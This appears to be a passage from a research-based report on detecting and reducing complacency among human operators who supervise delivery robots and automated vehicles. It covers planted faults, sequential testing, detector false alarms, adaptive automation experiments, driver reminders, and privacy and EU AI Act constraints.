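Buser and colleagues did the same kind of analysis with far more data, almost 1.2 million fakes shown to 728 screeners of hand luggage over four years. They found that reliability grew with the number of fakes as the standard Spearman–Brown formula predicts:

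new reliability = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r),

where r is the present reliability and k is how many times as many fakes the new score uses. If 93 fakes give a reliability of 0.7, for instance, twice as many give about 0.82.

| Reliability | Fakes needed per screener, first half-year | Fakes needed per screener, last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

Screeners saw 345 fakes per half-year on average. In the last half-year, more than 80 percent of them saw too few for a reliability of 0.8, and nobody saw enough for 0.9. The number needed rose because the average hit rate rose, which left less room for screeners to differ. The screeners may have become better at the job or just more familiar with the images.

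These numbers are large because the screeners were so similar. The results for the first half-year imply that their true hit rates had a standard deviation of only about 5 or 6 percentage points, and ranking people that close together takes a lot of evidence. A robot company that only wants to tell a good operator from a very poor one needs much less.

A reliable score could still measure the wrong skill, such as spotting fakes. To test this, Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which recruits tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners found 79 percent of these items. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had almost 1.5 times the odds of finding the item, which on an average test would mean a chance of about 85 percent instead of 79. The scores are therefore related to real detection, although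 an earlier study by other researchers found such a link in one data set but not in another.

Screeners found a larger share of the fakes than of the smuggled items, so a person who catches 90 percent of fakes may not catch 90 percent of real weapons. Some fakes may be too easy to recognise. In another study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of the fake images looked unrealistic.

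The hit rate also depends on how readily a person raises an alarm. In the hand-luggage data from 2005, screeners raised false alarms on anywhere from almost none to 19 percent of the bags without a fake. A screener who flags every fifth bag will catch more fakes even if they are no better at recognizing them. A robot company would have to count unnecessary interventions as well as misses, or it would reward operators for stopping robots that were working properly.

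### Rare faults and what planting does to them

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in images of overlapping objects. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. When some tools were common and others rare, people missed 11 percent of the tools that appeared in 44 percent of images and 52 percent of the tools that appeared in 1 percent.

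The effect seems to get worse at the low frequencies typical of real work. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

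None of these people were relying on automation, so rarity can cause misses without complacency. The searches also used still pictures. The review article *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that a screener's image stays until the screener moves on, while the signals in classic vigilance experiments soon vanish. A robot feed contains both lasting events, such as a stuck robot, and brief ones, such as a child running in front of a robot.

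Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, used a task closer to robot supervision. Participants continuously watched 8 to 20 pulsing disks for one that stayed faint too long. They also did worse when such events were rare.

Planting faults makes faults more common, which changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure. For example, an operator who works five shifts a week might meet one natural fault every two weeks. If the company plants four faults a shift, the operator meets 40 planted faults for every natural one. The score then measures how the operator performs when expecting a fault every couple of hours. If the company plants faults for a month as an audit and then stops, the operator will probably do worse afterwards than the audit suggested.

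This can be an advantage if the company keeps planting faults. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which students searched for rare letters. The students found more of the real targets when extra trials with known targets were scattered among the real trials. In the eye-tracking experiment, their hit rate rose from 68 to 76 percent.

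The improvement depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. In an experiment where people had to look for both Ts and Os, planting only one of the letters did not help them find the other. Their eyes went first to shapes similar to the letter they had seen most often in the planted trials, which may explain this. Planting worked even when people got no feedback, so Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to a change in people's estimates of how common the targets were.

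If this carries over to robots, a company that plants only stationary robots will train its operators to notice stationary robots, and their scores will overstate how well they notice faults in general. Their chance of noticing a frozen video feed may not change. However, letters on a white screen are much simpler than street scenes, and Becker and colleagues leave open whether varied examples of one category, such as weapons, would help people find the whole category.

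Planted events that don't resemble real ones may do harm. Half of Paavola and Moore's participants also had to respond to an occasional red circle, an idea borrowed from lifeguard practice. The circle was an extra task, not a fake example of the event they were looking for. Adding it narrowed the gap in detection between rare and common events, but only because people missed more of the common ones.

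More planted targets can also make people see faults that aren't there. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, added announced fakes to a simulated cancer-screening task, raising the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent. Hits and false alarms both rose compared with the usual arrangement, in which two people read every image, and there was no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from harmless marks. In the version with letters, people took 22.8 seconds on average to decide that a target was absent, up from 13.5. Only about 14 people did the initial searching in each version, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

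Chen and Howe also report that the effect of a short burst of common targets wears off within a few dozen trials. A company that wanted operators to keep expecting faults would therefore have to plant them throughout every shift.

### Artificial faults in robot and vehicle research

Published examples of planted faults used to score individual robot operators at work are hard to find. Researchers usually create artificial faults to test something else. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026), remote operators used a robot arm to fix staged breakdowns in an automated laboratory, such as a missing component. The operators knew there was a fault, so the study tested repair rather than monitoring.

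*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) came closer to measuring detection. The researchers gave a robot a false position for a bolt, about 4 centimetres from the true one, and had the operator take over when the robot went wrong. Operators could have spotted the error earlier, when they approved the robot's plan, but the researchers assumed that they had missed it. Testing operators at that step would have produced a detection rate.

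*BT-Agent* (2026) used artificial faults to test a program controlling a simulated robot. Some faults made the robot report success when it hadn't finished the job, which tested whether the program checked the outcome. The same fault would be a good test for a human operator who relies on a green status tile.

The wrong detours in the RoboLeader experiments and the dangerously parked cars in the driving simulators were also planted faults, but researchers used them to study groups of people in a laboratory. On real roads, developers have tried asking drivers questions instead. *Toward Measurement of Situation Awareness in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) presents Daze, a technique for asking drivers about events they have just passed. The researchers tried it in a simulator and on the road.

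Uber's self-driving unit applied for a patent on a stricter version. Donnelly, Haban and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle Operator Awareness System*, describe "awareness challenges" for an operator who sits in the vehicle or works remotely. The operator might have to name the colour of the car to the right or press a button. If the operator doesn't respond, the prompts get harsher and the vehicle eventually makes a safe stop. The earliest filing dates from August 2018, five months after the Tempe crash. The application doesn't show that anyone used the system.

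Asking the operator a question is safer than planting a fault because nothing appears to go wrong, but the question also prompts the operator to look. The operator in Tempe, who had answered an alert quickly, might have passed many such checks. A planted fault has to come without an alert to test whether someone would notice trouble unprompted.

### Inserting a fault into a live feed

An airport can pause a bag on the belt, remove the fake image and have the screener look again, but a company can't pause a moving robot in the same way. If the software shows a false picture of a robot, the operator can't see what the real one is doing, and a stop command meant for the false scene might halt the real robot in traffic. If the software blocks the command instead, it could also block one that the real robot needs.

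One solution is to plant faults only on robots that are parked somewhere safe, with the display showing them as working. A better one may be to add a fake robot to the operator's screen using recorded video, as hold-baggage systems add entire fake bags. No real robot then disappears from view, and the system can discard any commands sent to the fake one. The company could also show fake robots with nothing wrong, to count unnecessary interventions. It would have to include the fake robot when deciding how many robots the operator can handle.

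Even a safe planted fault takes up attention. An operator who spends two minutes on each of four planted faults in an eight-hour shift gives them eight minutes, or one-sixtieth of the shift. If a natural fault occurs once every two weeks, one would begin during a planted fault about once every 120 weeks for each operator, or about every eight days in a company with 100 operators. The software should therefore cancel a planted fault as soon as any real robot raises an alert, and reveal that a fault was planted as soon as the operator reacts, before anyone sends out a technician.

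Operators may also learn to recognise the fakes. Recorded video could show rain on a dry day or shadows that point the wrong way, and people in the same control room may warn one another. Someone who has seen 40 fakes for every real fault may assume that the next strange event is a test and respond slowly. The company could compare the scores with results from covert tests that use a real robot, staged under supervision on a closed street.

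### How many faults a verdict needs

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method in the 1940s for reaching a decision with as few observations as possible. The analyst updates a score after each observation and stops when the evidence is strong enough, rather than fixing the number of observations in advance. The example below assumes that a good operator misses 10 percent of faults and a poor one 40 percent, and that the company accepts a 5 percent chance of judging a good operator poor and a 5 percent chance of judging a poor one good.

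The score starts at zero. Each miss is four times as likely from a poor operator as from a good one, so it adds ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39. Each detection is two-thirds as likely from a poor operator, so it adds ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.41. The company judges the operator poor when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and good when it reaches −2.94.

Three misses in a row are therefore enough for a verdict of "poor", and eight detections in a row are enough for "good". An operator who misses one fault early needs 11 detections to get a verdict of "good".

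To find the average number of faults, divide the average final score by the average change per fault. A poor operator's score ends at 2.94 in 95 percent of cases and at −2.94 in the rest, which averages 0.9 × 2.94 = 2.65. Each fault changes it by 0.4 × 1.39 − 0.6 × 0.41 ≈ 0.31 on average. A good operator's score falls by about 0.23 per fault. This gives

2.65 / 0.311 ≈ 8.5 faults for a poor operator, and 2.65 / 0.226 ≈ 11.7 for a good one.

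| Source of faults | Time to a verdict, poor operator | Time to a verdict, good operator |
|---|---|---|
| One natural fault every two weeks | 17 weeks | 23 weeks |
| Four planted faults a shift | 2.1 shifts | 2.9 shifts |

That is about 9 faults for a poor operator and 12 for a good one. Wald's formula slightly underestimates both, because the score moves in jumps and usually overshoots the limit. Counting every possible sequence gives averages of about 11 and 13, with error rates a little below 5 percent. With natural faults, these higher averages would add three to five weeks.

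A company that waits for natural faults will therefore need four to six months to identify even a very poor operator, and by then the operator may have changed. Planting faults shortens this to a few days, which is the strongest argument for the method, provided the planted faults are realistic.

The verdict shows which of two miss rates fits the results better, but it does not estimate the operator's actual miss rate. An operator who misses 23 percent of faults will get each verdict about half the time. An operator who misses 26 percent would still detect ten planted faults out of ten about 5 percent of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. A perfect score on ten faults therefore rules out only miss rates above about 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Ruling out miss rates above 10 percent would take 29 detections in a row, and ruling out those above 5 percent would take 59. At four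 planted faults a shift, 59 faults would take 15 shifts.

A 5 percent error rate is also more of a problem when poor operators are rare. If 5 out of 100 operators are poor, the test will correctly identify about 4.75 of them and wrongly fail about 4.75 of the 95 good ones, so half of the operators it fails will be good. A company that restarted the test after every verdict would test a good operator about 80 times a year and could expect about four false verdicts. Reducing both error rates to 1 percent would raise the average numbers of faults needed to about 14 and 20 by Wald's formula, an increase that is easy to manage with planted faults but impractical with natural ones.

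Recognisable fakes weaken the test further. Suppose a third of the planted faults look artificial and operators always catch them. A poor operator who misses 40 percent of the realistic ones will miss only about 27 percent overall, and the test will clear about a third of poor operators instead of 5 percent.

The calculation also assumes that all faults are equally hard and that each result is independent of the last. Faults vary in difficulty, so an operator who happens to get the hard ones will look worse. If misses cluster, as when an operator has a bad hour, three in a row are weaker evidence about that operator's usual performance than three independent misses would be.

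### The warnings a continuous detector would give

Instead of waiting for faults, a company could run a detector that uses the interaction log or a camera to check the operator for complacency in each ten-minute window. Suppose operators are complacent in 5 percent of windows, and the detector flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. These figures are also assumptions, and no published log-based predictor has shown such accuracy for complacency.

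An eight-hour shift has 48 windows, of which 2.4 would be complacent on average. The detector would flag 0.9 × 2.4 ≈ 2.2 of those and 0.1 × 45.6 ≈ 4.6 of the others, so about one warning in three would be correct. A supervisor with ten operators would get almost 70 warnings a shift, of which about 46 would be false.

The detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 4.7 percent of good windows for half of its warnings to be right, and no more than about 0.5 percent for nine in ten to be right.

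The company might wait for two flagged windows in a row before it sends a warning. If a lapse lasted through both windows and the detector's mistakes were independent, about 81 percent of warnings would be right. The mistakes probably aren't independent, because someone who monitors carefully but rarely touches the controls could look complacent in window after window. The rule would also delay every warning by ten minutes and miss shorter lapses.

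### An average and a lapse happening now

Two operators can have the same average miss rate and need different treatment. One might miss a tenth of all faults at random, while another catches every fault for most of the shift but notices nothing for about 48 minutes of it. Both will miss about 10 percent of planted faults, and with four planted faults a shift, their records will look alike for a long time. Research on variation within a person suggests that operators also vary from day to day.

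Planted faults are a poor way to catch the second operator during a lapse. With four faults at random times in a shift, a 20-minute lapse has only about a 16 percent chance of containing one. For an even chance, the company would have to plant about 16 faults a shift, or one every half-hour, and operators would then be working in conditions very unlike ordinary supervision.

A single miss doesn't prove a lapse. In *Error-prone states in visual search*, Wolfe and Choi (2025) note that people looking for a T among Ls regularly miss 5 to 10 percent of targets in plain view. They cite earlier research in which missing a target once hardly changed the chance of missing it again in the same display. If an operator misses 90 percent of faults during a lapse and 10 percent otherwise, and lapses take up 5 percent of the time, one miss means a 32 percent chance that the operator is in a lapse. The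 same calculation gives the same chance for one warning from the detector.

Some misses probably come from a temporary state of mind. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people who searched for either rare or common targets and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason for missing the rare ones. This is consistent with the randomness that Wolfe and Choi describe, since a person's mind can wander whichever picture is on the screen. But it makes a low average score ambiguous, because the operator may have poor monitoring habits or may just lose concentration from time to time.

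| Method | Operator's average | Lapse happening now |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Weak indication only | No |
| Natural faults | Four to six months for a large difference | No |
| Planted faults | Days for a large difference, weeks or months for a small one | Only if a fault falls within the lapse |
| Share of needed checks made | Yes, where operators make many logged decisions | Yes, for the decision in question |
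| Log or camera detector | Possibly, after testing against planted faults | Possibly, but with many false warnings |

Planted faults could also provide the missing evidence on whether the detectors work. A company could record which time windows a detector flagged and compare how often operators missed planted faults in flagged and unflagged windows. If the miss rate was no higher in flagged windows, the detector would be useless, even if its signals looked convincing. With four faults a shift, the comparison would need many operators, because few faults would fall in flagged windows.

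Pooled data can also show when lapses are likely, without identifying who is lapsing. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security-research centre, cites a study in which TIP scores fell after ten minutes of screening when the workload was high. A robot company could look for a similar pattern. Over 20 shifts, 100 operators would together meet about 1,000 planted faults in each hour of the working day, or only about ten per operator. The pooled total would give a good chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 15 to 20 percent.

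## Experiments on acting when monitoring falls

A warning that an operator is complacent is useful only if someone can use it to get the operator checking the robots again before the next failure. Detecting the lapse and passing on the warning take time, and the operator then needs time to catch up with what the robots are doing. If these steps take longer than the lapse would have lasted anyway, the warning doesn't help.

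Suppose that every lapse would last M minutes if nobody interrupted it, that a detector catches a share h of lapses, and that recovery comes s minutes after a lapse begins. If s is less than M, warnings reduce the time operators spend in lapses by the share

h × (M − s) / M.

In an invented example, the detector needs ten minutes of data, a supervisor takes one minute to pass on the warning, and the operator needs two minutes to check all the robots, so s is 13. If lapses last 20 minutes and the detector catches 90 percent of them, warnings remove just under a third of the lapse time. Suppose the operator spends 5 percent of the time in lapses, and misses 90 percent of failures during them and 10 percent otherwise. The warnings would then lower the overall miss rate from 14 percent to only about 12.7 percent. If the detector waited for two flagged ten-minute windows to reduce false alarms,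 the lapse would be over by the time the warning came.

Warnings could do more against a lasting habit. The operator in the Tempe crash looked down throughout the trip, so a warning in the first 10 minutes could have affected the next 20, but only if it changed how she watched the road and didn't just make her look up once.

### Giving the task back for ten minutes

The best evidence that an intervention can restore monitoring comes from a flight simulation reported in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). The study tested adaptive automation, in which the machine's share of the work changes during operation. In three 30-minute sessions, participants did tracking and fuel management by hand while monitoring an automated engine task. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session.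 In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set criterion took it over. The control groups kept the automation throughout.

All the groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures, even though the automation was running again. This is stronger evidence of better monitoring than a change in how often people click or look.

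The fixed schedule worked equally well, which weakens the case for identifying complacent individuals. Since detection was low in every group, the criterion may have selected most people, making the two treatments nearly the same. Selection would matter more in a workforce with many good monitors, because it would spare them an unnecessary interruption. But selection requires a record of failures. If the automation missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, as the better automation did in the 1993 experiment, each person was judged on about eight failures. A robot company would have to plant faults to get that many so quickly.

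Switching back and forth might also have drawbacks. In a study by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, 18 people did all three flight tasks manually for ten minutes, then had one task automated for ten minutes, then did everything manually for another ten, and repeated the sequence four times. Automating one task helped people with some of the others, though less as they gained practice. The researchers found no lasting drop in performance when manual control returned, but with only six people for each automated task, they could have missed a modest one. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013), however, argues that the drawbacks of handing control over make such cycling a problem in the long term.

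In another experiment in the 1992 report, which had the same design as the main 1993 experiment, the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes to simulate a complete failure. People used to constant automation then detected more malfunctions than before, but fewer than people used to variable automation. Recovery can therefore be incomplete even after the automation stops working.

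At a robot company, the equivalent might be ten minutes in which operators judge every crossing without the robot's recommendation. This could do harm if the robot judges crossings better than they do. Suppose the robot misjudges one crossing in 1,000 and an unaided operator one in 100. Giving operators the decision for ten minutes in every 90 would double the overall error rate, from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. The company could avoid much of that harm by letting the robot block dangerous decisions.

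### Adjusting the automation to one person

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009), a US Army study, tested individual adjustment with robots. In simulated five-minute missions, 16 young adults identified targets found by a drone, helped a ground robot past obstacles, answered radio messages and pressed a key whenever an icon on the map moved.

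Halfway through each mission, after four icons had moved, the software could switch on an aid that identified the drone's targets. The fixed schedule gave everyone the aid at that point, while the adaptive schedule gave it only to people who had noticed too few of the four movements (the threshold was 50 percent).

| Condition | Map changes noticed | Questions about the situation answered correctly | Workload rating (0 to 100) |
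|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 22.6% | 29.7% | 42.5 |
| Aid for everyone | 42.9% | 58.2% | 32.5 |
| Aid for people below the threshold | 57.8% | 65.6% | 23.8 |

The adaptive schedule looks better than the fixed one, with about 35 percent more changes noticed. The article reports this gain as 54 percent in one place and 34 percent in another. The difference in answers to the questions was not significant.

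The researchers attribute the 15-point difference in average detection to the adaptive method's sensitivity to differences between people and within one person over time. However, participants fell below the threshold in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, so they nearly always got the same aid at the same moment as under the fixed schedule. Even if withholding the aid in the other four missions had raised detection from zero to 100 percent, the average would have risen by only about 6 points. Something else, perhaps partly chance, must explain most of the difference.

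Four changes are also a weak basis for judging anyone. A person who notices half of all changes on average would notice at most one of four about 31 percent of the time.

The study shows that an aid can help overloaded people notice more on a map. It didn't test whether they noticed automation failures. Its remedy was more automation, which makes sense for an overloaded operator but may lead a complacent one to check even less.

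Automation can also respond to brain activity. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues calculated an "engagement index" from EEG recordings by dividing the strength of faster brain waves (beta) by the combined strength of two slower kinds (alpha and theta). The software updated the index every two seconds and used it to switch a tracking task between manual and automatic control. Participants also had to catch failures of an automated monitoring system.

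Participants in the comparison group each got the same schedule of switches as someone in the brain-controlled group, regardless of their own brain activity. This is a good test of individual detection because the groups differed only in whether the switches were matched to the participant.

Performance did not differ significantly between the groups. People whose own brain activity controlled the switches detected 87 percent of failures, compared with 77 percent for the others. Each group had about 18 people, so by a rough calculation the true effect could be anywhere from 8 points worse to 27 points better. The experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but it gives a company little reason to buy the equipment.

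Among people on someone else's schedule, those with high complacency potential were worse at recalling the readings on other gauges, but among people on their own schedule, recall was similar whatever their complacency score. This result is also encouraging, but it was one of many comparisons, and it measured recall of gauge readings rather than detection of failures.

Letting operators choose when to use the automation did not work well either. In a second experiment, participants could press a key to automate the tracking for ten seconds. They managed fuel less accurately and reported more workload than people whose tracking was automated on the same schedule without their input. Bailey and colleagues suggest that making this decision became an extra task.

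### Cues for people who rely too much

A cue interrupts work less than a change of task does. In the drone experiment described earlier, Okamura and Yamada gave people a cue whenever their choices suggested that they were relying too much on the pothole-inspection software. The cue was a red triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." In bad weather the software's accuracy fell from 90 to 50 percent, and the researchers expected people to get more than 75 percent right by hand.

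The screen always showed how reliable the software was, but people without cues did not change their behaviour when they were over-relying on the software. People with cues did more of the inspections themselves, and one of the four cue groups was significantly better than the group without cues at telling potholes from clear road.

The cues improved decisions about who should do the inspection and somewhat improved accuracy. The experiment didn't test whether people who left an inspection to the software became better at noticing its mistakes. The comparison group got no cues, so a warning to everyone when the weather worsened might have worked just as well. If the software has a known weakness like this, a robot company could put a warning on the request itself, such as "low sun, check the signal", without assessing the operator.

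*Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) is a better test of timing because it compared cues given at chosen moments with cues given at random. Online workers had to read distorted letters in 60 images. For each image, they decided whether to read the letters themselves or leave them to a program that was right about half the time overall. The cue was the program's confidence in its answer.

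A model used each worker's past choices and the current image to predict how likely the worker was to rely on the program, with and without the cue. The software compared both predictions with the program's chance of success and used the difference to decide whether to show the cue. When cues came at random, workers made worse choices as the number of cues fell, but reducing the number had little effect when the software timed the cues using the model's predictions.

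This suggests that fewer cues can be enough if they are well timed, which matters for operators who already get too many alerts. But the advantage may come more from information about which images are difficult than from information about the worker. Fukuchi and Yamada describe a worker who stopped using the program after watching it fail three times in a row. The model still estimated about a 96 percent chance that this worker would rely on the program, possibly because it had learned to give too much weight to the image's blue background.

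The comparison was also imperfect because the results for random cues came from workers in an earlier round of data collection. Participants never had to watch for failures, so the experiment can show better delegation but not better monitoring.

### Learning to satisfy the reminder

Cues may work differently after people have had weeks to get used to them. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports how the 14 Tesla drivers adapted during their month with Autopilot. The car displayed a reminder if the steering wheel registered no turning force for a short time. Drivers could clear it by nudging the wheel, tapping the turn-signal stalk or moving a dial. If they did nothing, the warnings escalated until the car slowed to a stop and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

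Between the first and fourth weeks, first reminders became 26 percent more frequent per mile driven with Autopilot, while escalations fell by 64 percent. As the month went on, drivers looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often around the reminders, and they let go of the wheel sooner after a reminder ended. A manager who saw only the escalations would wrongly think that the drivers had become much more attentive.

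The reminders got drivers to touch the controls in time. But this result covers only the periods around reminders, so it doesn't show how attention changed over whole drives or whether drivers missed more hazards. The drivers also differed a good deal. Only four ever reached a lockout, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

Updated attention reminders didn't clearly solve the problem in another car. In a study described in the same IIHS release, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo with partial automation for four weeks. The last group had newer software with the updated reminders but was still distracted for more than 30 percent of the time the system was on. Unlike the earlier groups, these drivers did not become more distracted in the second half of the month, but IIHS had recruited them differently, so the software may not explain the difference.

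Robot operators could adapt in the same way to whatever their company measures. If the company counts the camera feeds they open, they can click through all of them every five minutes without looking. If it counts how often they look at each robot, they can meet the target by quickly scanning the screen. A test that uses planted faults is harder to pass without monitoring, as long as operators can't recognise the faults as fakes.

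### Measures for every operator

A company can take some measures without deciding who is complacent. The simplest is to tell everyone to pay attention, but this may achieve little. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance* (2014), Clegg, Vieane and colleagues varied how strongly instructions encouraged participants to feel engaged and accountable in a simulated process-control task. When a diagnostic aid failed after several routine faults, participants had trouble diagnosing and managing the next fault, and the instructions made comparatively little difference.

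Varying operators' duties has better support. In the 1996 experiment, participants were better at detecting failures after a fixed ten-minute return to manual work. A company could have operators alternate between watching robots and driving one by hand. The experiment tested something slightly different, since participants took over the same task they had been monitoring. Operators who drove one robot while still watching the others would also be doing two tasks at once, which is when people miss the most failures.

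The evidence for shorter watches is less direct. In the driving follow-up, detection fell between the first and second ten minutes, and airport screeners' scores fell after ten minutes under heavy workload. These results show that performance declines, but they don't show that shorter watches would improve total detection over a shift. The break between sessions may have helped people in Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment, but the questions they answered during it may have helped too. A company could test shorter watches by having teams rotate operators at different intervals and comparing the teams' miss rates on planted faults. It would have to count failures missed during handovers, when the new operator doesn't yet know what each robot is doing.

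Giving each operator fewer robots also has some experimental support. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser cite a study by Chen, Durlach and colleagues in which people detected fewer targets and were less likely to finish their missions on time when they supervised three military robots rather than one. This is evidence about overload, and reducing the workload may not help when it is already low. An operator with one very reliable robot may have so little to do that boredom becomes the problem, as it did for many people in the four-hour experiment with unmanned vehicles.

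When robots ask for help, the operator does not have to notice every problem unprompted. In the experiment by Mangalindan and Srivastava, most people performed better when the robot used a model of the supervisor to decide when to ask. But a robot can ask only about problems it has detected, and its request may draw the operator's attention away from other robots.

The Army researchers saw signs of this distraction in a preliminary experiment without the aid. Another 16 people noticed 35 percent of map changes while working with the drone, but only 13 percent when the ground robot had stopped and its status bar was flashing. The flash may have masked the change, or people may have been busy working out why the robot had stopped. In either case, an operator can miss a second robot's failure while answering the first robot's request. A display could help by listing what changed elsewhere during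 the request, so the operator doesn't have to notice each change as it happens.

Operators may also stay more involved if they can make small corrections without turning the automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners of partly automated cars. Owners whose cars allowed shared steering were 40 to 48 percent less likely to say they would stay hands-free in situations that would make most people uneasy. These are stated intentions, and people who chose different cars may already have differed in other ways. A similar feature for delivery robots would let an operator nudge a robot sideways without restarting its route.

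### Discipline, privacy and the law

How a company uses a warning affects whether the measurement keeps working. A private prompt to check the robots does little harm when it is wrong. If the same warning goes on a personnel file, an operator has good reason to learn what triggers it and avoid that instead of monitoring better. Fear of punishment could also make operators less willing to report their own near misses, which are some of the few natural failures a company can learn from.

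Disciplining an operator requires much stronger evidence than prompting one. Uber's cameras could show an operator breaking a rule by holding a phone, whereas a complacency score is an inference. If a detector wrongly flags 10 percent of ten-minute windows, a careful operator would collect about 100 false flags in 20 shifts, so even a long list of warnings may not indicate complacency. A company judging individuals should at least confirm the pattern with realistic planted faults, account for workload, and let operators see and challenge the record.

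Monitoring also collects information unrelated to attention. A camera aimed at someone who works from home may record family members, and heart data may reveal an illness. A company could reduce the intrusion by processing images on the operator's computer, keeping only the result, and deleting that result after a short time. If the company only wants to know which hours of the shift are riskiest, it can pool the results without names.

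Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include data about a person's face or behaviour. Its recitals exclude physical states from this definition, such as fatigue detected in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents.

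The definition doesn't mention attention. A system that only records which camera feed an operator looks at probably falls outside the ban, because it infers no emotion. A system that labels an operator bored or frustrated from facial expressions comes much closer to what is banned, and the company would probably have to rely on the safety exception. Even if a system falls outside the ban, the company has other duties. The Act lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour among its high-risk uses, and data-protection law also applies.

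The Act also directly addresses automation bias by requiring providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. This duty does not yet apply, and whether it will cover a particular robot depends on the robot's function and how the Act classifies it. The duty requires providers to support overseers' awareness of this tendency but not to measure each overseer's attention.
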